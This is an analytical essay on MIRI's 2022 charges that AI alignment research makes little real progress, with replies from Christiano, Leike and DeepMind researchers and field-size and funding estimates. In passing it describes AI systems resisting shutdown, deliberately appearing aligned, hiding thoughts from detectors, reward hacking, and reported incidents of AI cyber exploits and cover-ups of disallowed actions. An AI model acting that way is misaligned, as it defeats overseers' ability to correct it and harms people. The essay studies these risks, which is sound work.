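# MIRI's 2022 charges against the AI alignment field, and the replies

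## What MIRI charged in 2022, and against whom

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when the system is far more capable than they are. A small research field formed around this problem, growing slowly in the 2010s and faster from about 2020. In the summer of 2022, two members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organizations, harshly criticized the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that it was making no real progress and could not recognize progress if it occurred. Nate Soares wrote in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that most of its researchers were not working on the problem he expected to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) the year before, replied to Yudkowsky with his own list,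 accepting some of the charges and rejecting others.

All three accepted that AI was dangerous. Christiano (2022) began *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* by granting that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. The dispute was about whether the people trying to prevent this were doing anything useful, and whether Yudkowsky was in a position to judge them.

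### What the two sides meant by alignment

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky set a low bar for success. He would accept an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human ability or better across most fields) that carried out one enormous engineering task with less than an even chance of killing a billion people. He did not demand provable safety, or an AI that shares human values exactly, and he would count alignment as solved if anyone survived. He also thought the problem was solvable in principle, and expected that people with a hundred years and unlimited retries would find out which ideas worked.

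Yudkowsky was pessimistic because developers would get no second chance if they failed the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI able to overpower humanity. He allowed that they can learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand, but not from a mistake that kills them. Christiano agreed that developers have to get this try right, but objected that Yudkowsky often slid from there to the much stronger claim that experiments and failures before the critical try can teach nothing about alignment.

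One way to reduce the problem would be to build an AI that does not resist correction or shutdown, a property researchers call corrigibility. Its makers could then fix other mistakes they had made. MIRI looked for a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would let itself be shut down but would not try to bring about its own shutdown, and did not find one. Yudkowsky's explanation was that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on, since even a machine designed to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once it is switched off.

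MIRI's search for that description is part of agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents, goals and reasoning are. Most of the field worked instead on prosaic alignment, which tries to align AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods, usually by experimenting on existing models. Its researchers expect those methods, or close relatives, to produce the dangerous systems too.

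### The field in mid-2022

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* surveyed the field in August 2022. Its staff numbers are best guesses and the groups did not endorse its descriptions of them, but no better survey from those months covers both the groups' work and their size.

| Group | Main alignment work | Staff, August 2022 |
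| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | Mathematics of goals, agency and optimization | 11 researchers |
| ARC | Getting a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check; testing whether models could seek power | 3 researchers |
| OpenAI | Training on human feedback, then automating alignment research | About 30 on alignment, 100 on making models more capable |
| DeepMind | Debate between AI systems, models of how AI could go wrong, and others | 20–25 on two alignment teams |
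| Anthropic | Interpretability (reading a network's internal workings); helpful, honest and harmless language models | About 35 technical staff |
| Redwood Research | Interpretability; training against deliberately difficult inputs | 12–15 researchers |

Besides these, the field included university groups, such as Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley with about 20 people, and scattered independent researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there were about 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. By these rough counts, MIRI employed less than 5% of the field it was judging.

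Most of the money came from a few funders. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases updated in January 2024, the largest was Open Philanthropy, financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It had spent about $336 million on AI safety since 2017, and its grantees included ARC, Redwood and MIRI itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, came next. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individuals, with a median of $25,000. A new funder, the FTX Future Fund, gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August 2022. Yudkowsky's remark that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise appeared during this rapid spending. The fund collapsed in November, when its parent company went bankrupt.

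### How the exchange ran

Yudkowsky outlined these charges nine months before *AGI Ruin*. In early September 2021 he took questions in a chatroom from a group of mostly anonymous invitees, and MIRI released the transcript as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). Asked how he felt about the growth of the safety community, he answered that people like projects they know will succeed and end in a paper, which rules out real research at the start, and that more money would produce more low-quality work. He made exceptions for a few people. He thought Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that Christiano was one of the few people trying to have any, and that with ten more like him something might go right. He expected Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at Anthropic, to get too little done too late, but thought Olah was at least on a path to something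 important. He also credited the researcher Stuart Armstrong with useful work on the shutdown problem, and some people who had worked for MIRI with useful notions "here and there".

One of the invitees objected that big problems get solved through many small ones, an argument that recurs throughout the later dispute. Yudkowsky replied that they probably disagreed less about the value of small steps than about how much time was left. He expected to face a dangerous model that no one could interpret, and to have only a pile of papers on small problems that had never led to anything larger.

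MIRI followed the chat with the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of debates from September to November with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, ARC and Open Philanthropy. Much of the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano concerned the pace of AI progress, and they did not resolve it. Christiano expected developers to scale up existing techniques steadily, with the effects growing gradually and predictably over decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that it would probably arrive unexpectedly, and that it would quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world.

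*AGI Ruin* appeared on 5 June 2022. It has 43 numbered points: nine on why the problem is lethal and cannot be avoided, 27 on technical difficulties, and seven, in Section C, on the state of the field. Christiano replied on 19 June with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and said he had mostly stated the disagreements without argument. Two hours later, Yudkowsky challenged readers to write their own account of corrigibility. Soares's post followed on 12 July.

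The two MIRI texts differ a good deal in tone. Yudkowsky wrote about "almost all" of a field and named nobody in it. Soares discussed the research plans of Owen Cotton-Barratt, Evan Hubinger, Eric Drexler, Andrew Critch and others, mostly through dialogues with imagined versions of them. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of the plans, and had checked only a few of the dialogues with the people they depicted. He also insisted that everyone he discussed was virtuous and no more to blame for a failure than people who had never tried.

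### What the indictment contains

Read together, the two texts make at least five separate claims:

- Researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish, and money cannot fix this by hiring geniuses from other fields (points 38 and 40).
- The field has no "recognition function", Yudkowsky's phrase for the ability to tell real progress from work that only looks like it (point 38).
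- Other people cannot find the lethal difficulties unless someone points them out (points 39 and 41).
- There is no plan (point 42).
- Most research agendas miss the hard part of the problem, which for Soares is above all the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities generalize widely and its alignment does not.

Any of these charges could be true while the others are false. A field full of people chasing publications might still include some who can pick out the few good papers. Researchers with excellent judgment might have no plan because the problem is young. The agendas might all fail to address the sharp left turn because no such turn is coming, in which case the omission would do no harm.

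Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about why the outlook is bad. Yudkowsky called the problems "out of reach" of the people working on them. Soares called the problem "normally hard" and blamed the lack of effort. In *A central AI alignment problem*, the post before his July one, he called it flatly false that his pessimism came from an extraordinary technical difficulty. If Soares is right, redirecting people would help. He wrote that a hundred fairly independent agendas aimed at the core would make him think the odds might be favorable, even if he doubted each one. On Yudkowsky's account in *AGI Ruin*, the same people would mostly fail even if redirected. Yudkowsky's wish in 2021 for ten more Christianos suggests that the gap is narrower than the 2022 texts make it look, although he was asking for rare people rather than for more attempts, as Soares was.

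In his reply, Christiano conceded much of the complaint about misdirected work. He wrote that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties, because people drift toward whatever is most tractable and are not picky about which problem it helps with. He thought relatively few researchers were effectively focused on the technical problems that matter most for existential risk. He also conceded part of the criticism about the plan, but none of the criticism about whether others could find the difficulties. A later essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, accepts a different set of MIRI's claims. It agrees that alignment research was not on track and that current techniques will fail once humans can no longer supervise the models, but it rejects Yudkowsky's doom outright and calls the problem a solvable one on which machine-learning researchers can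 do real science. People could therefore have a low opinion of the field in 2022 without accepting MIRI's forecast.

### The charge that there is no plan

In point 42 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that worlds that survive have a public, written plan by this stage and had one decades earlier. In this world, he wrote, every candidate plan fails as soon as he points out its holes. He claimed that most organizations have no plan because he has not found the time to shout at them, and that only a few realize they should produce a pretend one to look better. In point 43, he added that key people in a surviving world look for flaws in their own plans, while people in this one propose solutions and leave others to refute them. When someone in a surviving world raises a new lethal problem, he wrote, they get either a solution or a reason why it will not arise.

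Yudkowsky's charge that "there's no plan" was doubtful as a literal statement even at the time. In August 2022, Larsen and Lifland summarized OpenAI's approach as training on human feedback and then using AI to automate alignment research. They understood Christiano's aim as building a minimal AI that can help with safety research. OpenAI's plan was also definite enough to attract detailed criticism. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that an AI research assistant would probably not help safety work more than it helped the rest of the company build AGI, since an aligned AGI is likely much harder to build than an unaligned one. A plan can be that definite and still have a large hole, and Yudkowsky's charge holds up best as a claim that none of the existing outlines had survived hostile criticism.

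Christiano's eighteenth point of agreement with Yudkowsky is that no current plan for aligning AI is particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification. He described the prevailing attitude as planning to learn about the problem if it turns out to be real, and to improve the methods along the way. If the problem proves severe and emerges quickly, he added, everyone would be much better off with a clearer plan made further in advance, though people would still have to adapt it. But in his twenty-sixth disagreement he denied that worlds where humanity survives have a plan in the sense Yudkowsky wanted. He wrote that Yudkowsky did not seem to have an accurate picture of what successful plans look like in the real world, and he saw no reason to defer to him about it.

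Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had evidence about surviving worlds, since nobody has observed one. Yudkowsky inferred the plan from his idea of how a competent civilization behaves. Christiano disagreed in three sentences and gave no example of a dangerous technology that people mastered without a plan, which would have helped his case. Their agreement matters more here than their disagreement, because it ties the value of a plan to something people can argue about. An advance plan matters most if the trouble is severe and comes fast. Yudkowsky expected that case, with a sharp gain in ability breaking many safeguards at about the same time. Christiano expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous, which would leave time to iterate. The dispute over the plan largely continues the 2021 dispute over the pace of progress.

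Christiano pointed out a weakness in his own position. He wrote that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so reality will not force them to solve it until it is too late. Learning and correcting then depends on someone choosing to make corrections that the market doesn't require. This does not show that surviving worlds have a written plan decades ahead, but it does suggest that anyone who plans to iterate needs to explain who would stop, and on what evidence.

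Soares made a milder complaint that is harder to dismiss. He compared alignment to a field that works on contingency plans but not on a Plan A, and to pandemic experts who put most of their effort into getting people to eat better. He thought the existing plans were for easier situations than the one he expected, though he did not deny that some might help.

### The 2025 version of the list

MIRI keeps a revised text of *AGI Ruin* on its website, under Yudkowsky's name and last updated on 21 May 2025. Most of the technical points are close to the original, but Section C is much shorter. It keeps the claims that the field selects for people who work on problems where they can appear to succeed, that the field has no way to recognize real progress, and that a billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise. It also keeps the sentence that surviving worlds have plans, although point 42,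 which said "There's no plan", is gone. The revision softens the description of the harder projects that researchers avoid, from ones they would fail at to ones they are "likely to fail at".

The revision mostly cuts what Yudkowsky had written about himself and about other people's abilities. He had claimed that he worked all this out with no prompting, and that a core researcher is someone who could have written the list from scratch. He had also called himself humanity's only "gamepiece" able to do it, and complained that the world was leaving the job to one tired man with health problems. The revision also drops an aside, in the point on the first critical try, about how badly a scientific education prepares people for such puzzles. The main addition is a claim that people who say their goal is AGI put less diligence into finding what might go wrong than ordinary engineers put into double-checking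 a bridge. This criticism is aimed more at the companies building AI than at the researchers trying to make it safe.

A change of audience explains most of the cuts to Section C, and they should not be read as a retraction. A closing note describes the section as abridged but gives no reason. The 2022 text assumed readers who already knew the basic arguments for AI risk. The revision explains those arguments and opens with a public statement on extinction risk that hundreds of scientists signed. MIRI had also changed by then. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists its technical research as closed in 2024 and lists MIRI again, from the same year, as an advocacy organization. Readers new to the subject have little use for a ranking of who in a small community could have written what. The cuts do show that the rest of the case can be made without the claim that only Yudkowsky could see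 it, so rejecting points 39 and 41 does not answer point 38.

The 2025 text still uses GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as its example of a mind nobody understands, and still describes the release of GPT-4 on Twitter as a future possibility. Whoever revised the text probably didn't check each sentence against the present, so the fact that point 38 remains does not amount to a new judgment on the three years of research since 2022.

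## Who enters the field and what its incentives reward

Point 38 of *AGI Ruin* attributes the field's lack of progress to who joins it and what earns them funding. Yudkowsky starts from the premise that the people available can't solve the lethal problems. Someone who sees this has little reason to take a job working on them, so the field fills with people who would have joined anyway. He claims that almost all of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, because that yields a paper and a grant. If they tried a harder problem, they would fail, and the only benefit would be that humanity died with slightly more dignity. He also implies that people with papers and grants go on to hire and supervise the next entrants, who learn from them what a successful project looks like.

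Most of this is true of any science. Biologists also need papers and grants, prefer problems they can solve, and train students to do the same, yet biology makes progress. The argument therefore also needs the premise that alignment researchers can appear to succeed without succeeding, and that funders cannot tell the difference. Yudkowsky supplies this premise in the same point when he denies that the field has a recognition function, meaning a way to tell real progress from apparent progress. If reviewers can usually tell a real result from an empty one, wanting to publish pushes researchers toward real results, and the complaint about incentives is much weaker.

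### Soares's account of the newcomers

Soares warned that his impression of the people entering the field might be unfair. He thought many brought plans that missed the problem completely, and gave Owen Cotton-Barratt's interest in training AI systems to be truthful as an example. Many others, he said, studied some local behavior of current models and called it alignment. A few worked on making AI more capable so that they could "stay near the action", and very few attempted the hard part. He made an exception for interpretability, which he endorsed and thought was getting the effort it deserved.

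He thought the people studying current models were watering down the word "alignment" as well as wasting effort. In his view, they could persuade themselves that the problem is easy because a language model learns to answer moral questions as readily as it learns to explain jokes. This helps explain Yudkowsky's remark that new money would produce noise that drowns out progress. On this account, weak work does harm if it convinces funders and newcomers that someone is already solving the problem.

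People can also have a considered reason for avoiding the hard part of alignment. One of the researchers behind the truthfulness proposal replied under Soares's post that the proposal was never meant to solve the hard part. The researcher could not yet see that part clearly and expected that working on it too early would produce work that missed the point. Meanwhile, truthfulness might attract talented people who would not otherwise think about alignment. An outside observer cannot distinguish this choice from drifting toward easy problems, so counting the people who avoid the hard part does not show how many do so because of incentives.

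Another comment, a review posted the following year, took the argument about incentives further than Soares had. The reviewer saw very little progress despite the talent, funding and prestige flowing into the field, and blamed an expert class that is almost bound to believe its own work is good and tractable, because its salaries and social standing depend on that belief. This can happen without anyone choosing a problem cynically. That also makes the charge harder to answer, because researchers would sincerely report progress even if the reviewer were right.

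### Optimists and geniuses

In point 37, Yudkowsky describes a familiar life cycle. A young scientist takes on a problem, ignores the cynical veterans who say it is hard, finds out that it is, and becomes a cynical veteran. A new field has no veterans. His example is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on artificial intelligence. The proposal said that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. This was far too optimistic, but everyone survived the mistake. If the first major failure in alignment kills everyone, nobody will be left to become a veteran. Yudkowsky advises researchers to adopt now the pessimism they can predict they would reach later.

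The reasoning is sound within limits, because anyone who can predict which way they will change their mind should change it already. But it does not establish how much they should change it. New projects usually turn out harder than their founders expect, so an optimist has reason to become less optimistic, but a researcher who already expects alignment to be very hard has no further change to predict.

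In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argued that alignment researchers can fail repeatedly and learn from it, so the field's veterans need not all be dead. He pointed to toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that nobody can yet meet, and theoretical questions nobody can yet answer. He allowed that some of the highest-level questions will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. The field also had a few veterans already. Soares wrote in a footnote that he had tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and failed.

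In his twelfth disagreement, Christiano singled out the passage about bright-eyed optimists. He wrote that Yudkowsky's claims about how research works are not grounded in the history of science, familiarity with functioning academic disciplines, or research experience. He cited two predictions he considered wrong, one about the Higgs boson and one that AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. Two predictions are weak evidence for such a broad criticism, but Yudkowsky's evidence is no stronger, because Dartmouth is a single case that he picked knowing how it turned out. To show how often early optimism misleads a field, Yudkowsky would also have to count the fields where the optimists were right, which neither he nor Christiano did.

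Yudkowsky argues in point 40 that paying people of proven brilliance $5 million apiece would not solve the selection problem or produce great alignment work. He reasons that funders can identify geniuses only in fields with tight feedback loops, where everyone soon knows which results are good. Those people may not do equally well without the feedback. They also chose fields in which their talent would show, even if humanity needed it elsewhere. And whatever aptitude alignment requires is rare, so most of them probably lack it. He concedes that very talented people in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading are a better bet than someone picked at random.

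Yudkowsky had slightly more hope for funders credibly promising large sums to anyone who produces good work, and paying once they have seen it. They would handle payments to people who might do good work later separately. Funders could then judge the work itself instead of guessing from credentials, which favors well-known geniuses. But Yudkowsky says in the same point that funders cannot judge the work without his direct supervision. If the wrong people judged it, a prize would reward the appearance of success just as a grant does. Researchers would also need some other income until they were paid, which favors people with savings or a company salary.

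### What Christiano and DeepMind's researchers accepted

In his fourth agreement, Christiano conceded that researchers drift toward tractable work, and he named low concern with the long-term future in particular as a second cause, which point 38 leaves out. The two causes need different remedies. If researchers avoid the central problem because they don't care much about it, a funder can look for people who do. That won't help if only visible success earns money, because people who care will learn to avoid the problem too.

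In his nineteenth agreement, he explains why ordinary scientific habits might fail here. Researchers in other areas often choose problems that are tractable or just barely out of reach, such as a benchmark they can make progress on. People chose alignment because it was important, and nobody has made sure that the game is "fair" or that the problem has a solution. Habits that work well when researchers can choose their own questions could therefore lead alignment researchers away from the question they were supposed to answer.

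That is a large part of the selection argument, but Christiano did not make the rest of it. He wrote about "many" projects, while Yudkowsky had written about almost all researchers. He did not say that the problems are out of reach, that researchers cannot recognize progress, or that more money would mostly be wasted. He also described his own research as focused on cases in which almost every factor works out against us, which suggests that he was not looking for easy successes.

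In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated the 43 points and published the results without names, as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. None of the seven points about the field was among those with the most agreement. Points 38, 41 and 43 were among the most controversial, and points 39 and 42 drew some of the strongest disagreement. Two respondents said they could not evaluate point 38 because the answer depends on where one draws the boundaries of the field. On point 40, one asked what anyone had actually tried. One who mostly disagreed with point 37 replied that humanity is generally quite risk-averse, citing the US drug regulator and overprotective parents. That reply is weak, since drug regulators learned much of their caution from drugs that had already harmed people, and Yudkowsky's point is that nobody would survive an AGI disaster to learn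 from it.

The survey is less informative about point 38 than it looks, because some respondents rated only the organizers' short versions of the points. The short version of point 38 was that the field is not productive on the lethal problems and that incentives favor easier successes. It left out the claims about the recognition function and the billion dollars. The organizers also found that people often agreed with a statement but not with what it implied for the risk, and wished they had asked for a separate rating of each. In a later note, the person who ran the survey guessed that the team's opinion had stayed about the same or moved somewhat toward disagreement, but had not surveyed the team again. No other group seems to have repeated the survey.

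Even so, the split on point 38 counts slightly against the strongest version of the incentive argument, that salaries determine beliefs. If that were true, these eight people should all have rejected the charge, since they earned their living from alignment research at a company building advanced AI.

People outside the field have no salary to protect, but they know less about it. In April 2026, a LessWrong writer called lc went through Yudkowsky's list point by point in *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* and judged much of it harshly. lc gave no verdict on the points about the field, explaining that someone outside it would lack the experience to dispute them.

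### The billion dollars

Yudkowsky's prediction that a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise" was hypothetical in 2022. The field has grown a good deal since then, though by less than the headline figures suggest. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compares 400 full-time workers in 2022 with 1,100 in 2025. The first figure comes from an older and narrower count. Adding up the organizations in the 2025 lists that already existed in 2022 gives a much higher starting point:

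| Full-time workers | 2022, original estimate | 2022, from the 2025 lists | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical research | 300 | about 390 | about 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | about 290 | about 500 |

The higher figures for 2022 are probably too high, because they assume that each organization has always been its present size. Technical research therefore grew by somewhere between 55% and 100% in three years. The apparent fivefold growth in policy work comes mostly from counting more organizations. The 2025 figures are also uncertain, because their author made an intuitive guess for each organization after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter argued from the size of past corrections that the true number could be 50% to 100% higher, although the change of method explains some of those corrections.

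Funding figures are less reliable. *Field Building Analysis*, a page on an online wiki, puts philanthropic funding at $110–130 million for 2024. That total was presumably a projection, because the page cites a survey from January 2024, the same survey of grant databases that supplied the 2022 picture. At that rate, philanthropists would need eight or nine years to spend a billion dollars. Open Philanthropy alone had averaged just under $50 million a year since 2017. These figures exclude what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety staff.

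Headcount gives a better estimate of total spending. If the numbers rose evenly, the field used between 3,000 and 3,600 person-years from 2022 to 2025. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year including overheads, which is probably low for the companies, that comes to about a billion dollars, a little over half of it for technical research. So something close to Yudkowsky's experiment has taken place. He predicted a poor ratio of progress to noise, but a doubling in the number of researchers doesn't show whether he was right. Someone would have to judge the research they produced, and he said the field lacks that ability.

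Judging by the growth in staff, most of the money went to model testing and interpretability. The technical organizations founded since the start of 2023 employ about 240 people by the same estimates. About 100 work at three organizations that test models for dangerous abilities and behavior, and about 65 work on interpretability. Only one person works on agent foundations, an area that shrank from about 17 people to eight over the period, mainly because MIRI closed its technical program. The categories are crude because each organization is counted in only one, but the trend is clear enough.

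The selection argument predicts this pattern, because tests on existing models give quick results that are easy to publish. The pattern also has other explanations. Half of the testers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that exists because ministers wanted to know what the models could do. Interpretability is the area that Soares exempted from his criticism. Anyone who agreed with Christiano that experiments on today's models teach something about tomorrow's would have directed researchers to much the same areas. The pattern supports the point Christiano had already conceded, that researchers gather where they can make visible progress, but it does not show that the progress is unreal.

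This is worse news for Soares than for Yudkowsky. The field roughly doubled but produced few new attempts at the core of the problem like those MIRI used to fund. Another commenter on the headcount estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety research. If that is right, safety researchers are a shrinking share of the people working on advanced AI.

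### MIRI's own incentives

If depending on a salary discredits a person's judgment, it also discredits MIRI's, since MIRI had staff and donors too, including one donor it shared with several of the groups it criticized. An institute that raises money to work on a neglected core problem benefits if people believe everyone else is neglecting it. Pessimism also protects a group's reputation, because having few results looks better if the problem is nearly impossible.

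Soares disclosed the most direct conflict of interest himself. Of the four or five research approaches he counted as aimed at a piece of the hard problem, MIRI supported about three. He explained in a footnote that MIRI funds, or offers to fund, nearly every researcher whose work he sees as both novel and relevant to the hard problem, so he thought it was no coincidence that he felt more positive about their work. This could mean that MIRI pays for research because it is good, or that Soares thinks it is good because it resembles what MIRI pays for. Readers cannot tell which from his list, and outsiders have the same difficulty with an OpenAI researcher who thinks OpenAI's approach is promising.

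MIRI's pessimism about its own research counts in its favor. Soares wrote that at the past decade's rate of progress, the directions MIRI supported would take about a century to yield the understanding needed to align a mind. An organization that only wanted to protect its salaries would have kept describing its research as promising. The reviewer who complained about an expert class praised Soares for his willingness to question the tractability of a field to which he had given much of his life. But once MIRI turned to advocacy, pessimism no longer went against its interests, since a campaign to halt AI development is easier to justify if alignment research is failing.

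Incentives are therefore a good reason to check someone's work, but they don't show whether the work is wrong. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* suggested looking at technical debates where the details matter. If employees of AI companies are as deluded by their incentives as MIRI's supporters believe, their critics should win such debates easily. The commenter thought that critics such as Ryan Greenblatt and Steven Byrnes were doing better in those debates than MIRI was.

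## Whether the field can tell real progress from noise

Yudkowsky's argument about incentives depends on his claim that the field lacks a recognition function, a term he never defined. In practice, it would be a procedure, such as peer review or an experiment, that accepts real progress much more often than work that only looks like progress. The result would also have to come early enough for researchers and funders to act on it.

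Most engineers can tell from results whether their work succeeded. A bridge stands or falls, and a team that wants a more capable AI model can soon see whether a change improved its scores. In point 21 of the list that MIRI keeps online, Yudkowsky argued that alignment lacks this feedback. In his view, training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that fits every training case and would have terrible results in other circumstances. Such a goal causes no failures during training, so neither the training process nor the researchers get a signal that anything is wrong.

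Only the first critical try would show whether alignment methods work, so researchers have to develop them on weaker systems and hope they carry over. Yudkowsky expected that many would not. Some problems may first appear at dangerous levels of ability, and others may return after an early patch has suppressed them. The worst case is a model that deliberately looks aligned, because researchers could not use behavioral tests to distinguish it from a model that really is.

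These arguments concern tests of behavior and don't settle whether researchers can judge a proof or a reading of a model's internal workings. Yudkowsky separately objected to relying on the internals, because training a model against a detector of bad thoughts also trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. That is a good reason to keep such a detector out of training, but a weaker reason to distrust it as a final check.

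### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the charge. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers, of which 2% are real progress, and its evaluators accept 60% of those and 30% of the rest. They accept 12 papers that are real progress and 294 that are not, so only 3.9% of the accepted papers are real progress.

| Case | Real papers accepted | Empty papers accepted | Share that is real |
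| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 12 | 294 | 3.9% |
| Ten times the funding and papers | 120 | 2,940 | 3.9% |
| Evaluators accept every real paper | 20 | 294 | 6.4% |
| 20% of papers are real instead of 2% | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Evaluators accept 1% of empty papers | 12 | about 10 | 55% |

The share of accepted papers that are real depends on the proportion of all papers that are real and on the ratio between the acceptance rates for real and empty papers. That ratio is 60 to 30 here, so acceptance doubles the odds that a paper is real, from 1:49 to 2:49. Extra money changes neither quantity if it buys more of the same work, which is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's remark about a billion dollars. Getting better at recognizing real papers hardly helps either. Almost all the improvement must come from rejecting more empty papers or attracting people who write fewer of them.

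The example also shows a weakness in the charge. With ten times the funding, the accepted pile contains 120 real papers instead of 12. If someone later finds a better test, they can pick those papers out. The extra money is therefore wasted only if the better test never comes, if it comes too late, or if the empty papers mislead people in the meantime.

Several mediocre checks can also combine into a decent one. A second panel with the same acceptance rates, judging independently, would raise the share of real work to about 7.5%. Further panels would raise it more, though each would also reject some real work. But if the second panel learned its standards from the first, it would accept the same empty papers and barely raise the share.

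Taken literally, having no recognition function means accepting real and empty papers at the same rate. Nobody knows the actual rates for alignment research, because measuring them would require a list of which papers were real. Yudkowsky's practical conclusions would follow from a much weaker claim. If real progress is rare, most accepted papers will be empty even when acceptance doubles the odds that a paper is real.

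### Learning before the critical try

Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot before the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he described the difficulty as much more institutional than scientific, because a company can ignore what researchers find and keep building.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most specifically about deception. Yudkowsky argued in point 13 that if we know nothing else about the order in which problems appear, we should guess that deception appears somewhere in the middle. About half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would then appear only after models had begun deceiving their makers. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. He argued that everyone dies if they fail to solve it, so the later problems matter only if they succeed, and then they can go on to study those problems.

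This reply leaves out a third case, in which researchers wrongly believe they have solved deception and study the remaining problems with the help of a model that is misleading them. Christiano's argument holds only if researchers can tell whether a problem has been solved or merely suppressed, and Yudkowsky denies that they can.

Christiano was right that researchers would be able to study the problem early. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic listed things that Claude and other AI systems had already done, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. His team now spends much of its time investigating such incidents. By Yudkowsky's arithmetic, half of the problems may still be ahead, but researchers have encountered this one while they can still recover from it.

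Christiano has become less hopeful about what such failures teach. He returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He wrote that watching them break might suggest a repair, but that he wouldn't bet on it. A model that hacks a website to earn reward may be doing much the same thing as a more capable model that tries to take over a government, so the later failure may not offer any new clue. Yudkowsky had worried that weak systems would hide the problem. Christiano thinks they show it clearly, but he worries that the usual repair, penalizing the bad behavior, may teach models to avoid being caught.

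Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter that compares the field to alchemy. Alchemists experimented for centuries and picked up useful techniques, but they had no theory of what their materials could and could not do. To Yudkowsky and Soares, the confident plans of AI companies sound like those of a science at that stage. The comparison supports their complaint about missing theory better than it supports their charge that the field cannot recognize progress. Alchemists could have recognized success, since assayers had good tests for gold, but they failed because nobody understood why their methods could not turn lead into gold.

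Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its argument for a single try assumes a sudden jump in AI's abilities, an assumption the book does little to defend. If abilities grow gradually, researchers can keep testing and correcting their methods on slightly stronger systems. Christiano made a similar point in 2022, writing that developers would train AI continuously as its intelligence increased and would never need one big transfer from weak systems to strong ones.

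Even if AI grows more capable gradually, there is still a critical try, because at some point an AI that could not overpower humanity is followed by one that can. But the smaller the step between them, the more researchers can learn from testing the earlier one. Rocket engineers often lose the first complete engine even after testing every component, but they would be worse off if they had only worked with fireworks before. Collier's objection therefore weakens the claim that today's experiments are uninformative, but not Yudkowsky's claim about how dangerous the last step is.

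### Checking and generating

Christiano's nineteenth disagreement is about whether people can check work they could not have produced. Yudkowsky had argued that humans cannot trace the consequences of a plan made by an AI much smarter than they are, and that any plan they could fully trace would be too weak to save the world. Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in almost every area of research and development.

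Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team at the time, defended the same principle at greater length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He noted that most computer scientists believe many problems have solutions that are quick to check but very slow to find, and that shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. He also gave counterexamples, such as nutritional supplements, which often don't contain what the label promises. Buyers would need a laboratory to find out, so the market fills with poor products. Alignment research, as Yudkowsky describes it, resembles the supplement market.

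Leike's most relevant evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once gave some papers to two separate committees. He estimated that writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. They agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highest. He called this an incredibly high rate of agreement.

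The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree about 62% of the time, so 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks. At that rate, each committee would reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right, since two committees with the same blind spot could both accept a worthless paper. Leike granted that his figures only concern what gets a paper into NeurIPS.

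Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, conceded more on theoretical work. He wrote that researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual alignment research is real progress, and that the best available measure is whether other researchers think it is. Yudkowsky was saying nearly the same thing about this part of the field. Leike concluded that researchers should prefer work they can measure and improve step by step. Yudkowsky would answer that such work may not be what matters.

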